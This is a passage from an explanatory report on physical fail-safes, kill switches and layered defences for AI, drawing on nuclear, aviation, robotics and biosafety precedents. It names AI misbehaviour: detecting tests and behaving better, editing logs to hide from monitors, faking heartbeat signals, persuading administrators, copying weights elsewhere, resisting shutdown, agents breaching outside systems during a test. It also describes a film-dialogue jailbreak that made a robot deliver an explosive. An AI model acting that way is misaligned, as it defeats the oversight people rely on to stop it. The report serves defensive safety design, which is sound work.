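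Voting helps too. *Software safety assessment and the Sizewell B applications* (Betts and Welbourne, 1992) describes two protection systems at Sizewell, each of which has four redundant channels and acts when two of them agree. Suppose each channel independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of giving a false signal in a given period. A system that acted on any one signal would have about a 0.4% chance of tripping falsely, while one that needs two has about a 0.0006% chance. The drawback is that three broken channels can block a necessary trip, whereas all four would have to break if one signal were enough. Both calculations are optimistic, because similar channels tend to fail together.

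Attempts to prevent false alarms can also create a common fault. In 2005 an Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London drained the tanks that fed two of its engines, despite having plenty of fuel in other tanks. The computer controlling fuel transfer had a fault, so its commands never reached the pumps. A separate device monitored the fuel level, but the aircraft's warning computer ignored its alarm unless both fuel-control computers had failed. The backup could therefore warn the crew only if the aircraft correctly detected that the primary system had failed. Littlewood and Rushby suspect that the designers added this condition to avoid false alarms.

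A monitor can cause danger even when it works as designed. In 1997 the pilots of American Airlines Flight 903 were trying to recover from a series of stalls when their main instrument displays went blank. A monitor had triggered an automatic reset because it detected a roll rate above 40 degrees per second, which its designers had considered physically implausible and therefore a sign of an electronic fault. The aircraft really was rolling that fast. Proving that the monitor was free of faults would not have helped, because its designers had chosen the wrong thing to measure.

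### What carries over to AI

When motivation shaping is paired with a physical constraint, A is the AI's motivations and B is the constraint. A fails when the AI tries to do something seriously harmful, and B fails when the hardware does not stop it. The theorem is attractive here because the only information developers need about A is an estimate of how often it fails, not when or why.

Even that estimate is hard to get. According to Littlewood and Rushby, random testing can give credible evidence for failure rates down to about 1 in 10,000. But each test situation must be as likely to come up as it is in real use, and the testers must be able to recognise a failure when they see one. If a model can tell that it is being tested and behaves better as a result, its test record is not a fair sample of its behaviour, and more tests would make the estimate more precise but not more accurate.

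A good estimate can also go out of date. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) warns that an AI agent may change after it is approved, as it stores information and takes in outside material. *AI Alignment as a Systems Problem* (2026) argues that guarantees about behaviour hold only while their assumptions remain valid. It is therefore safer to assume a high value for PA. Even if PA is 1, meaning developers give the AI's motivations no credit, the bound still limits the chance of failure to roughly C + PB.

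The claim that a simple layer is possibly perfect carries over much better. Engineers can trace every path by which current could reach a robot's motors and check that one switch interrupts them all. The switch has no training history, and the AI's capability does not affect it, provided the AI cannot reach or influence it.

Some developers are applying the same approach to software boundaries. *Containment Verification* (2026) presents a machine-checked proof about a boundary around an AI agent, and the proof holds no matter what the model does or how it was trained. It still depends on the boundary having the right rules, on the software tools that check and compile it, and on every real-world effect passing through the boundary. A forgotten network connection would let the agent bypass the boundary. A hardware switch has the same weakness if the robot has a second battery that the switch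 doesn't disconnect.

The trigger is the most serious problem. At Sizewell B, the protection systems shut down the reactor when measured plant signals go outside defined limits. Few harmful acts by an AI can be measured so clearly. Littlewood and Rushby note that the concept of perfection doesn't suit the link between what a monitor measures and the event it is meant to detect, because that link works better on some occasions than on others. The trigger therefore has a failure rate, and its failures may well coincide with A's.

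Suppose a power switch has a 0.1% chance of a design flaw, but its trigger misses 30% of the AI's harmful acts. If the first layer fails, the second then has about a 30% chance of failing too. Improving the trigger would reduce that figure far more than perfecting the switch. If the trigger is another AI model or a tired supervisor, the second layer is no longer simple.

The crucial step in the proof may also fail. It assumes that a flaw in B does not make A more likely to fail, but an AI that can plan might misbehave because it has found such a flaw.

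### The case for guarding AI instead of aligning it

Rushby and Robin Bloomfield, a specialist in system safety at City St George's, University of London, draw on this kind of engineering in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (2024, updated June 2025). They conclude that developers should trust the AI itself as little as possible and instead surround it with simpler systems, or *guards*, that check its behaviour as it runs. Ideally, at least one guard would be a conventional system that engineers fully understand. Bloomfield and Rushby are blunter in *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* (2025), where they call aligning opaque AI an "intractable problem" and write that "we should stop trying to align AI models".

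A strong argument for pairing a complex layer with a very simple one is that testing alone can't show that the complex layer is extremely reliable. If a system runs for some number of hours without failing, and nobody knows anything else about it, the chance that it will run for as long again without failing is only about 50–50. To support a rate of one failure per billion hours, the standard for catastrophic failures in airliners, testers would need about a billion failure-free hours, or around 115,000 years. Aircraft manufacturers avoid this by understanding and checking how their systems work. Engineers who are already 95% confident that a system has no faults can expect it to run for about ten times as long as the test. Developers don't understand trained models well enough to start with that confidence.

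Bloomfield and Rushby add that an AI's serious faults may be numerous and individually very rare. They use an example from the safety engineer Philip Koopman that compares two systems. One has 100 faults, each causing a failure once in 100 million demands, and the other has 100,000 faults, each causing a failure once in 100 billion. Both systems therefore fail about once in a million demands. After a billion demands, developers will have seen almost all the faults in the first system but only about 1% of those in the second. Fixing those faults would make the first system nearly faultless but leave the second almost as dangerous as before. If AI models are like the second system, training away each observed failure will do little to reduce the risk of serious ones.

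They also distrust safeguards inside the model, because these rely on the same picture of the world as the behaviour they are meant to check. If a self-driving car's perception system misses a pedestrian, a safety check that uses the same system will miss the pedestrian too. In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, Bloomfield and Rushby compare relying on adjustments to the AI model to "the fox guarding the henhouse". *Agent Safety Should Be a Runtime Contract* (2026) takes a similar view and points out that computer security made the same change, from trusting that important components were correct to placing controls around them.

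This is a strong case for adding guards, and in some applications a simple guard is enough. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of an AI-controlled drone that is safe as long as it stays within a certain block of airspace. A conventional navigation system, separate from the AI, can check the drone's position and take over if it strays. Sometimes designers can change the job so that a simple guard is enough. An automated shuttle bus with its own fenced track does not need a guard that can recognise cyclists.

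But many jobs cannot be simplified in this way. A guard for a car in city traffic has to identify what is on the road, which usually requires AI. A cruder guard that brakes for any obstacle would handle only some dangers and might brake far too often. More advanced perception has its own problems. In 2018, an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Its sensors first detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or something else, and never correctly predicted her path.

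General-purpose AI is harder still to guard, because a guard would have to identify the purpose of a request as well as its content. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that when a language model rewrites an essay, its guard may be unable to distinguish helping a non-native speaker from helping a student cheat. They accept that guards for such systems can offer only weak assurance. For artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match or exceed people across a wide range of tasks, they write in their report, "It is infeasible to guard these systems". They turn instead to ways of ensuring that the AI's goals agree with people's, but in their later paper they tell developers to stop that work.

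Bloomfield and Rushby's reasoning also suggests why motivation shaping is worth keeping even where guards work. Nuclear plants often have an intermediate system that keeps the reactor within safe limits, so that the disruptive emergency shutdown is rarely needed. They recommend a similar middle layer for self-driving cars, even one that uses AI and has only weak assurance, because it would make emergency braking rarer and therefore more tolerable. Better motivations could do the same for a physical fail-safe. *Beyond Component Testing* (2026) likewise concludes that monitoring a system as it runs is necessary but does not replace the evidence gathered before its release.

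If PB is 0.01 and C is 0.00001, reducing PA from 1 to 0.1 cuts Littlewood and Rushby's bound from about 1% to 0.1%. If C is 0.05, the same improvement cuts it only from about 6% to 5.1%. So motivation shaping can add a lot to a good physical layer, but only if few faults affect both. Developers also need reason to believe that PA has fallen, and Bloomfield and Rushby are right that good test scores are not enough.

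The advice to stop alignment work also rests on Bloomfield and Rushby's view that AGI is far off. In their October 2025 paper, they call the threats from AGI "remote", arguing that it needs "real intelligence" and that people owe their power mainly to cooperation. But in the report they had updated four months earlier, they concede that AGI might be developed in the near term. Their later view looks weaker still in late 2026, when AI agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and can work together in large teams. The systems that Bloomfield and Rushby consider impossible to guard may therefore arrive much sooner than their later paper suggests, and for those systems their report offers little besides getting the goals right and making society more resilient.

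## What would a physical fail-safe for an AI consist of, and what can it not stop?

Bloomfield and Rushby doubt that anyone can guard a general-purpose AI well, because the guard would have to work out the purpose of each request. A power switch can stop an AI without any such analysis, but somebody or something has to open the switch at the right moment, and switching the AI off has to leave people safer than before.

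### Detect, decide, act, reach a safe state

A fail-safe has to detect a problem, decide whether to respond, act, and bring the system to a safe state. A household circuit breaker does all of this in one small device. Excess current heats a metal strip, which bends and releases a spring that opens the circuit, leaving the house without power but safe. A fail-safe for an AI would probably consist of separate pieces of equipment run by different people, and it would fail if any part did.

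| Part | In a data centre | On a robot | What independence requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect | A meter on the network cable | A force sensor in a joint | Readings that the AI cannot alter |
| Decide | Administrators who vote | A supervisor or a safety controller | Information that does not come through the AI |
| Act | A switch that cuts power and network links | A switch in the motors' supply | Separate wiring and power |
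| Reach a safe state | Computers off, with no copies running elsewhere | An arm at rest with its brakes on | Equipment that works without the AI's help |

The trigger consists of detection and decision. An AI that can edit its own activity logs can hide from any monitor that reads them. Readings from a meter on the network cable are harder to falsify, but they show only how much data leaves the building, not whether it is a customer's video or a stolen copy of the model.

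The alarm then needs its own route to the people who decide how to respond. If it goes through the company's messaging system, where AI agents also work, a misaligned agent could delay it or reply that all is well. Staff also stop being an independent check if they ask the AI to summarise its logs or explain whether an alarm is real.

The switch needs a power supply outside the AI's control, and it should open if that supply fails. Electricians use a *contactor* for this, a heavy-duty switch that springs open when its electromagnet loses current.

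A fail-safe that defaults to "off" is only as reliable as the signal that keeps the system running. On many trains, the dead man's switch is a pedal that triggers the brakes when released. In 2003, near Waterfall, south of Sydney, a driver died of a heart attack, but his body kept the pedal down, and the train ran on and derailed. To guard against this, many modern trains sound a buzzer every minute or so and brake unless the driver responds. A fail-safe for an AI would similarly need evidence that the AI's supervisors are paying attention, which an open connection to their desks does not provide.

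### The Guillotine design

In April 2025, Mickens, Radway and Netravali, computer scientists at Harvard and Princeton, published *Guillotine*, a design for a data centre that includes all four parts. *Guillotine* proposes a new kind of *hypervisor*, a system that runs other programs in isolation and controls their access to the hardware. Much of the design concerns special processors and software, but it also includes a physical layer in case an AI defeats both.

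The design has six levels of isolation:

| Level | What happens to the model | How it could return to normal |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | It runs, and the hypervisor monitors its inputs and outputs | |
| Probation | The hypervisor restricts its inputs or outputs, or records more of its activity | Administrators lift the restrictions |
| Severed | It loses all contact with the outside but stays switched on for inspection | Administrators restore contact |
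| Offline | Every processor loses power, and switches physically disconnect the cables | Staff reconnect the cables |
| Decapitation | As offline, but the switches also damage the cables | Staff replace the cables by hand |
| Immolation | Fire, flooding, an electromagnetic pulse or another physical means destroys the installation | None |

Only the last three levels are strictly physical constraints. Probation and severance depend on the hypervisor's software, so an AI that took over that software could ignore them. The destructive levels protect against the AI persuading someone to plug the cables back in.

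Seven administrators control the isolation levels from a console with its own connections to the hypervisor's processors. Any three can tighten the isolation, but relaxing it takes five. An AI that wanted to prevent a shutdown would also have to win over five administrators, because if it won over only four, the other three could still order it.

This makes wrongly tightening the isolation, which is the safer error, much more common than wrongly relaxing it. If each administrator independently has a 10% chance of misjudging a situation, at least three will wrongly vote to tighten the isolation about 2.6% of the time. At least five will wrongly vote to relax it only about once in 5,700 times. However, administrators, like computer programs, may not fail independently. If a forged message fools all of them on one occasion in a hundred, they will wrongly relax the isolation at least 1% of the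 time, more than 50 times as often as if their errors were independent.

Mickens and colleagues also include a *heartbeat*, a signal that the console and the hypervisor's processors send each other at regular intervals. If either side stops receiving the signal, the system goes offline, so an AI could not free itself by cutting the connection to its supervisors.

The heartbeat has the same weakness as the train pedal. A hypervisor under an AI's control could keep sending the signal, and the console would not react. The paper also has the console control the kill switches, but it doesn't specify what would open them if the console failed. One solution would be contactors that need a continuous signal to stay closed.

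The hardest part of the design is the misbehaviour detector. Mickens and colleagues treat it as a black box, writing that defining rogue behaviour is a "subtle matter involving interdisciplinary reasoning". Their hypervisor would give the detector data including the model's inputs, outputs and internal calculations. They suggest that the detector might screen requests, filter answers or interrupt calculations associated with harmful content, but say that the best method depends on the model and its uses. All of these methods are more complicated than a bending strip of metal, and each will miss some harmful behaviour.

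The detector is also part of the software hypervisor. Mickens and colleagues want the physical layer for cases where an AI has broken through the software, but by then the AI may have disabled the alarm as well. The console lets the hypervisor request only tighter isolation, so an AI that controls the hypervisor cannot use it to loosen isolation. But the console cannot make a compromised detector raise the alarm. The administrators would have to notice the problem some other way, so the physical layer could be far more likely to fail once the software has failed than the reliability of the switches would suggest.

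A simple sensor or limit outside the hypervisor would help. For example, the only outgoing cable could run through old network equipment that cannot carry more than 10 megabits a second. That is enough for roughly 200,000 words of text a second, but copying out a one-terabyte model would take more than nine days, so nobody would have to recognise the theft immediately. The limit is always on, so it needs no trigger, but it does not stop harmful text.

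All this equipment needs people to maintain it, and an AI might persuade a technician to alter the hardware or connect something new. Mickens and colleagues therefore call for tamper-evident parts and regular in-person inspections, modelled partly on those that verify nuclear weapons treaties. Their system is still a design, so nobody has measured how often its parts would fail.

### Emergency stops and force limits on robots

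Robot makers have much more experience with physical fail-safes. Under ISO 13850, the international standard for emergency stops, the stop must override all the machine's other functions, and releasing the button must not restart the machine. The control system may cut power to the motors at once, or bring the machine to a controlled halt and then cut the power. The button may supplement guards and other protection but may not replace them.

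The 2025 edition of ISO 10218, the main safety standard for industrial robots, also covers robots that share a workspace with people. It incorporates earlier guidance on how hard such a robot may press against different parts of the body. The limit is about 140 newtons for a hand, roughly the weight of a 14-kilogram object, and about 110 newtons for the abdomen.

An emergency stop can prevent almost any harm that involves movement, if a person notices in time and can reach the button. A force limit acts within a fraction of a second without anyone's help, but it responds only to excessive force, which many harmful actions never produce.

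In Penn Engineering's *What it will take to make AI-enabled robots safer* (2026), George Pappas, an engineer at the University of Pennsylvania, gives the example of a robot pouring hot water, which is fine into a mug but not onto someone's hand. The forces on the robot's joints would be the same in both cases, so a force limiter that allowed the first would also allow the second.

*Beyond alignment* (Robey, Ravichandran and colleagues, 2026), a *Science Robotics* paper with Pappas as senior author, argues that robots run by general-purpose AI models need safeguards that account for context. Alexander Robey, the first author, told Penn Engineering that predefined limits were often enough when robots worked in predictable places, because engineers could anticipate most of the risks. AI-enabled robots accept a much wider range of instructions and work in homes and hospitals, where the same movement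 can be helpful or dangerous.

The researchers recommend clearer written rules for the AI, safety checks at several stages between instruction and movement, and training on data about what is safe. These measures might prevent the accident with the hot water. But the rules and the training are forms of motivation shaping, and a check that understands context will usually need an AI model of its own. The robot would detect danger better, but its safeguards would be somewhat less independent.

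In one attack that Robey and colleagues discuss, for example, researchers used instructions written as film dialogue to persuade a chatbot controlling a robot to deliver an explosive device, despite the manufacturer's safeguards. The dialogue would not have affected a friction clutch, but the clutch would not have stopped the delivery. Robey and colleagues make a good case that fixed limits are insufficient, but that is no reason to remove them. An AI that has misunderstood its surroundings may still hit someone, and the limit will work despite the misunderstanding.

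### What developers have in place

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, published in April 2025, proposes "two lines of defense" against misalignment. One is training and oversight meant to give the model acceptable goals. The other is a set of measures around the model, such as monitoring and access control, meant to limit the harm if its goals turn out to be wrong.

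Google DeepMind's approach follows the same reasoning as pairing motivation shaping with physical constraints, but its second line of defence is mostly software. Some programs check the AI's actions, and others control which files and tools it may use. These controls can recognise far more kinds of misbehaviour than a circuit breaker can, but they would fail if every program the AI can reach were hostile.

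The safety frameworks that OpenAI and Anthropic had published by 2025 similarly concentrate on testing models, protecting their weights from theft and controlling who can use them. They give little detail about equipment that would cut a model's power or network links. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) comes closer to a physical limit. It describes restricting how fast data can leave the systems that hold the company's model weights. Whether that restriction passes the hardware test depends on what enforces it.

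A developer can also take a model out of service with ordinary commands. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to shut down two of its models on national security grounds, according to TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI*, and Anthropic withdrew them. This shows that an order can work when the company cooperates and the models don't resist, but it is little evidence that one would stop an AI that is trying to keep running.

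### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires that people overseeing a high-risk AI system be able to bring it to a safe halt with a stop button or similar procedure. High-risk uses include recruitment and the operation of critical infrastructure. The rule does not guarantee a physical constraint, because a button on a screen could satisfy it. The requirement was due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing it.

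The United States has no general requirement that developers keep a way to shut off their models, according to *Lawmakers push AI kill switch after OpenAI models go rogue*. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would create one. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that it was still in committee in late November.

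The bill covers systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to develop, if the company sells access to them and earned at least $500 million from them in the previous year. These companies would have to maintain a "technical capability" to stop a model from running, cut off its users and shut it down. The bill leaves the method to regulators and does not require a hardware switch. It allows on-site inspection after a shutdown order to check that the company has obeyed.

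The bill's trigger is slow. A company would have 15 days to report a serious incident. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a shutdown only after determining that such an incident had occurred and consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. Incidents include interfering with a lawful shutdown instruction, unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or causes $100 million in damage, and hiding something from a monitoring system. Including concealment is sensible, but a company can report it only after detecting it.

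The definition also excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". Broadband Breakfast notes that the Hugging Face breach began inside a test, with a model that OpenAI had not released. The government could argue that the exclusion stopped applying once the agents reached outside systems, because the bill defines red-teaming as happening in a controlled environment. It would be better to settle this in the bill than during an emergency.

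A rival bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk, before any harm had occurred. The order could cover training and internal use, but the bill does not explicitly require developers to maintain the means of carrying it out. A law that combined the two bills would provide both the means to suspend a model and the authority to do so before harm occurs.

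California has also moved towards a shutdown power without yet adopting one. Governor Gavin Newsom revived the idea of a kill switch in September, two years after vetoing a bill that contained it (Kuang, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*, 2026). His order asked experts to consider a shutoff but did not require one (CBS News, *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation*, 2026). In November he released recommendations that call for letting the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, and for independent safety tests throughout training, development and deployment (Newsroom America, *Newsom Unveils Plan for Emergency AI Shutdown Powers and Mandatory Safety Standards*, 2026). Early tests matter because an AI could cause harm before its developer releases it.

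### Copies running elsewhere

A switch can stop only the computers connected to it. Large commercial models already run in several data centres at once, and the software that manages them moves work away from any site that fails. If engineers cut the power at one site, the software might treat the shutdown as an ordinary outage and send the AI's tasks to another. A shutdown would therefore have to cover every site or disable that software.

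No central switch can shut down every copy of an open-weight model. Once a developer has published the weights, anyone with suitable computers can run a copy, and the developer cannot recall it. A model that copied its own weights to outside computers would be similarly hard to shut down, and possibly nobody would know where the copies were.

In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (2025), Michael Vermeer of the research organisation RAND imagines an AI that has spread around the world and threatens a catastrophe. He examines three drastic responses that the United States might attempt alone and at short notice, and finds none of them reliable.

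One physical fail-safe would be to detonate nuclear weapons in space, so that the electromagnetic pulse damages electronics on the ground. Buildings and built-in protection would shield much of the equipment, but nobody can predict to what extent. The pulse would probably also cripple the power and communications people would need to respond, and other nuclear powers might mistake the detonations for an attack.

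Shutting down the internet would be difficult because it has no central off switch. Its design gives data many alternative routes, and much of the equipment lies outside American control. Even a partial shutdown would disrupt finance, traffic control and public safety. Vermeer adds that a shutdown could slow an AI's spread but would not remove the copies already running.

He thinks specialised AI programs that hunt down the rogue system, or compete with it for computing power, are relatively more promising. They are also speculative. A program capable of defeating a powerful AI might need so much freedom that people could lose control of it too.

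Vermeer deliberately left out local measures, such as cutting power to a data centre, and suggests they would probably be a better choice where authorities can identify specific targets. His study therefore supports building local fail-safes and using them early. He concludes that countries should plan their responses together before a crisis, and that prevention matters most because there may be no effective remedy afterwards.

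Finding the data centre to switch off may take time. RAND ran an exercise in which participants acted as senior US national security officials during a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. According to RAND's *Infinite Potential*, a key need was to work out who or what was responsible. Officials cannot order a shutdown until they know which data centre is running the agents, and if it is abroad they will have to persuade another government.

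### Harm before the stop

Switching off an AI does not reverse what it has already done. If an agent copies a password, the password still works after the agent has stopped. If it publishes instructions for making a weapon, people can still read them.

Computer code can also keep running without the system that released it. In November 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a self-copying program that spread to thousands of computers, much faster than he had expected. Switching off the machine he launched it from would not have stopped the copies already running on other machines.

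Even when a stop would end the harm, it may come too late to prevent most of it. If an AI does damage at a steady rate, then

harm before the stop = rate of harm × (time to detect + time to decide + time to act)

On 1 August 2012, faulty software cost Knight Capital, an American trading firm, more than $460 million in about 45 minutes, or roughly $10 million a minute. Staff knew something was wrong but could not find the cause, and they made matters worse by removing correctly installed code from seven working servers. At the average rate of loss, an automatic cut-off that acted within one second would have limited the damage to about $170,000, while a committee that took ten minutes to agree would have let it reach about $100 million. That is the level of damage at which unintended conduct would count as an incident under the AI Kill Switch Act.

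Under the formula, engineers can reduce harm in two ways. They can shorten the delay, which usually means replacing people with an automatic trigger and accepting more false alarms. They can also lower the rate of harm with a limit that is always on. For example, robot standards restrict a robot to 250 millimetres a second while a person inside its safety fence is teaching it by hand. If it takes half a second to notice a problem and stop the robot, the arm travels about 12 centimetres, compared with a metre if it were moving at two metres a second.

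### When stopping is dangerous

Some machines have no readily available safe state. If someone presses the emergency stop while a walking robot is carrying a patient, cutting the power immediately could make the robot fall and cause the injury the button was supposed to prevent.

A controlled halt would let the robot put the patient down and kneel before losing power, but it needs the sensors, motors and control software to keep working for several more seconds. If the same AI runs the robot's balance and its tasks, a fault in the AI may disrupt the halt. A separate, simpler controller could take over and lower the robot, although it would have to handle slopes, stairs and whatever the robot was holding. In 2025, standards writers were working on ISO 25785-1, a separate safety standard for industrial robots that actively keep their balance.

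Software services can have the same problem. If a hospital relies on a model to sort emergency calls, switching the model off may delay ambulances. The AI Kill Switch Act would have regulators consider the risk to critical infrastructure, and whether companies should be able to move customers to a backup system or an earlier version of the model. TechTarget advises technology chiefs to consider shutdown provisions in their contracts with AI suppliers before any law requires them.

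An earlier version of the AI is a convenient backup, but if it shares most of its training with the current version, it may also share the fault that led to the shutdown, just as two similar pumps can fail in the same harsh environment. A simpler system, or enough trained staff to do the job by hand, would be more independent. Both cost money even while the AI is working well, and staff who never do the job may forget how.

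The more that people depend on an AI, the more evidence they will want before switching it off. Stopping is worthwhile if

probability that the alarm is real > cost of stopping ÷ harm that stopping would prevent

Suppose a shutdown would cost $1 million and, if the alarm were real, prevent $1 billion of harm. Administrators should then shut the model down if the chance that the alarm is real exceeds 0.1%. If more businesses come to rely on the model and a shutdown costs $50 million, that threshold rises to 5%. Reasonable administrators will then use the switch less readily, even though it works as well as before.

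### The practical cost of false alarms

Some alarms that pass such a threshold will be false, and people who have to put up with false alarms often find ways round the device. Many powerboats have a cord that connects the driver to a switch that stops the engine if the driver falls overboard. Boat owners commonly fasten the cord to the boat instead because it is more convenient, and some people have died or lost limbs as a result.

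Administrators of an AI system could do something similar by making the detector less sensitive or by approving restarts without much thought. Guillotine requires five votes to bring a model back online, but after thirty false alarms in a row, the administrators may barely look at the evidence for the next shutdown.

Graded responses make this less likely, because a weak alarm need not lead to an expensive shutdown. Administrators could put a model on probation while they investigate and disconnect it only if the evidence grows stronger. Destroying the hardware requires a much higher standard of proof. If a data centre costs $10 billion, burning it down to prevent $1 billion of damage would be a mistake even if the alarm were certainly real. Only a threat that cutting the cables could not contain would justify destroying it.

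## What have other dangerous technologies taught about layered protection?

Nobody has yet had to rely on a complete physical fail-safe to stop a powerful AI, so there is no record of how well one works. But engineers and scientists have used layered protection for decades in nuclear power, genetic engineering, radiotherapy and nuclear weapons. The records from these fields include both disasters and successes, and some show why a second layer worked or failed.

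### Nuclear power and the flood at Fukushima

Nuclear engineers began by putting barriers between radioactive fuel and the outside world, then added more layers as accidents exposed gaps. The standard account is *Defence in Depth in Nuclear Safety* (INSAG-10, 1996), which a group of experts wrote for the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the intergovernmental body that publishes nuclear safety standards. The report sets out five levels of protection, each of which takes effect if the one before it fails.

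| Level | Aim | Main means |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prevent faults | Cautious design and careful construction and operation |
| 2 | Detect faults and return the plant to normal | Control systems and monitoring |
| 3 | Control the accidents that designers planned for | Emergency cooling and other safety systems |
| 4 | Limit accidents worse than those | The containment building and trained staff, using any equipment that still works |
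| 5 | Limit the harm from radiation that escapes | Sheltering, evacuation and food controls outside the plant |

The IAEA prioritized prevention because a plant behaves more predictably in its normal state than after something has gone wrong. This is another reason to keep motivation shaping even when physical constraints are good. Operators also may not use one level of protection as an excuse for neglecting another, or keep a reactor running without one level because the others still work.

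The five levels also have to be independent. If they are, each needs only moderate reliability, which engineers can check from ordinary operating records. The IAEA warned that a fire, flood or earthquake could both cause an accident and disable the response to it. But it also gave a severe flood as an example of an "extremely unlikely event".

On 11 March 2011, an earthquake cut the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan off from the power grid. The three running reactors shut down automatically and the emergency diesel generators started, as designed. Reactor fuel keeps giving off heat after the chain reaction stops, at first about 6% of full power, so the cooling systems still needed electricity. Less than an hour later, a tsunami about 14 metres high hit the plant, which its owner had prepared for one of about 6 metres. The water flooded the basements that held most of the generators and switchboards.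 Only one generator kept supplying power, and three reactors melted down.

The plant did have some diversity. Three of its generators were air-cooled, so they could run without the seawater pumps that the tsunami wrecked. Two of these stayed dry but were useless because the water had flooded their switchboards. The third stood on higher ground and had a working switchboard. It supplied reactors 5 and 6, and neither melted down.

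More generators in the same basement would have made little difference. Suppose each generator has a 1% chance of failing when needed, and one power cut in a thousand comes with a flood that disables everything in the basement. Two generators there will both fail in about 0.11% of power cuts. Adding a third only lowers this to 0.10%, whereas moving one of the original two uphill lowers it to 0.011%. Routine tests would not show the advantage of moving one, because engineers run them when the basement is dry.

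The world's power reactors have run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years, and five have had severe meltdowns: one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima. That is about one per 4,000 reactor-years, whereas the IAEA's 1996 target for new plants was less than one per 100,000, though all five reactors were older designs. A single tsunami caused the three Fukushima meltdowns, so treating them as independent failures would misrepresent the risk.

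After Fukushima, regulators strengthened the levels of defence in depth but kept the framework. The IAEA's *Assessment of Defence in Depth for Nuclear Power Plants* (2024) still uses five levels, and the agency's *Application of the Principle of Defence in Depth in Nuclear Safety* (2024) extends the approach to small modular reactors. Many operators have also bought portable pumps and generators, which they store away from the reactors.

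AI developers can copy a check that Fukushima's owner failed to make by tracing everything each fail-safe needs to work and looking for a single event that could remove it. But they can't count on having as much time to respond. The IAEA noted that most severe reactor accidents develop slowly enough for staff to diagnose the problem and restore some equipment. Fukushima's staff had hours at one reactor and days at the other two, while Knight Capital's faulty software did its damage in 45 minutes.

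### Weakened bacteria and stronger laboratories

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms and grow the combination, called *recombinant DNA*, in bacteria. They usually used *E. coli*, a species that lives in the human gut. Some biologists feared that a bacterium carrying genes from a tumour virus, for example, might escape and spread. In July 1974, a committee of leading researchers called for a pause in certain experiments. In February 1975, about 150 scientists met at Asilomar, California, and recommended matching containment to each experiment's estimated risk (Congressional Research Service, 1982).

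*Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) described two kinds of containment. Physical containment meant equipment such as safety cabinets and airlocks. Biological containment meant using bacteria that could not survive in nature, together with vectors, the pieces of DNA that carry foreign genes into a host, that could not spread to other organisms. This is the closest precedent for pairing motivation shaping with physical constraints, because the scientists changed the organism as well as the equipment around it. They expected biological barriers to limit any spread the most and considered physical ones an additional safeguard.

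| Risk | Physical containment | Biological containment |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Lab coats, no food or drink, prompt disinfection | No special requirement |
| Low | Restricted access, no pipetting by mouth, safety cabinets for work that creates aerosols | Existing hosts and vectors, with safer ones as they become available |
| Moderate | Gloves, filters on vacuum lines, air pressure kept low so that air flows inwards | Hosts and vectors much less able to multiply outside the laboratory |
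| High | Airlocks, showers on leaving, treatment of exhaust air and waste | Rigorously tested hosts and vectors that can grow only in the laboratory |

Both kinds of containment became stricter as the risk rose, but scientists could trade some of one for some of the other. For example, Berg and colleagues assigned work with well-characterised pieces of certain animal viruses to moderate-risk laboratories, but the work could move to low-risk ones once safer hosts and vectors existed. Researchers had to test these "disarmed" organisms rigorously before relying on them. Berg and colleagues also wanted to defer some experiments, including copying DNA from highly dangerous microbes and growing more than 10 litres of bacteria that could make harmful products.

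In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much of America's medical research, turned the Asilomar recommendations into formal guidelines. The guidelines were stricter than the recommendations, according to NIH's *Guidelines. Recombinant DNA research*, but bound only research that NIH supported. They assigned each type of experiment a physical containment level, from P1 to P4, and a biological containment level. For *E. coli*, the biological levels ran from EK1, an ordinary laboratory strain, to EK3. EK2 required that no more than one cell in 100 million be able to maintain the foreign DNA outside special laboratory conditions. EK3 set the same limit but required tests in animals and other realistic environments to confirm it.

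The trade-off between physical and biological containment was explicit for experiments on random fragments of primate DNA, which might contain hidden viruses able to infect people. Researchers could generally do these experiments in a P4 laboratory with an EK2 host or in a P3 laboratory with an EK3 host, so a host with one more level of biological containment made up for a laboratory with one less level of physical containment.

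Even EK2 bacteria needed physical containment, because a litre of dense culture can contain a trillion cells, and a survival rate of one in 100 million could leave 10,000 survivors. An AI system that handles a billion requests a day poses a similar problem, because even a tiny failure rate would produce many failures.

The first EK2 host was χ1776, a strain that Roy Curtiss and his colleagues at the University of Alabama in Birmingham had weakened in several ways. It could not build its cell wall without a chemical that is scarce in nature, and bile in the gut would kill it. It was also slow and awkward to grow, and many researchers disliked it and went back to hardier strains as the guidelines relaxed from 1978 onwards.

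No escaped organism from this research is confirmed to have caused an outbreak, but that is weak evidence that the containment worked. Talbot, an NIH official who later reviewed the guidelines, wrote that the risks were still hypothetical. If the organisms were never very dangerous, a much weaker system would have had the same record. The more useful lesson is that the scientists began with strict limits, postponed the experiments they thought most dangerous, and loosened the rules as they learned more.

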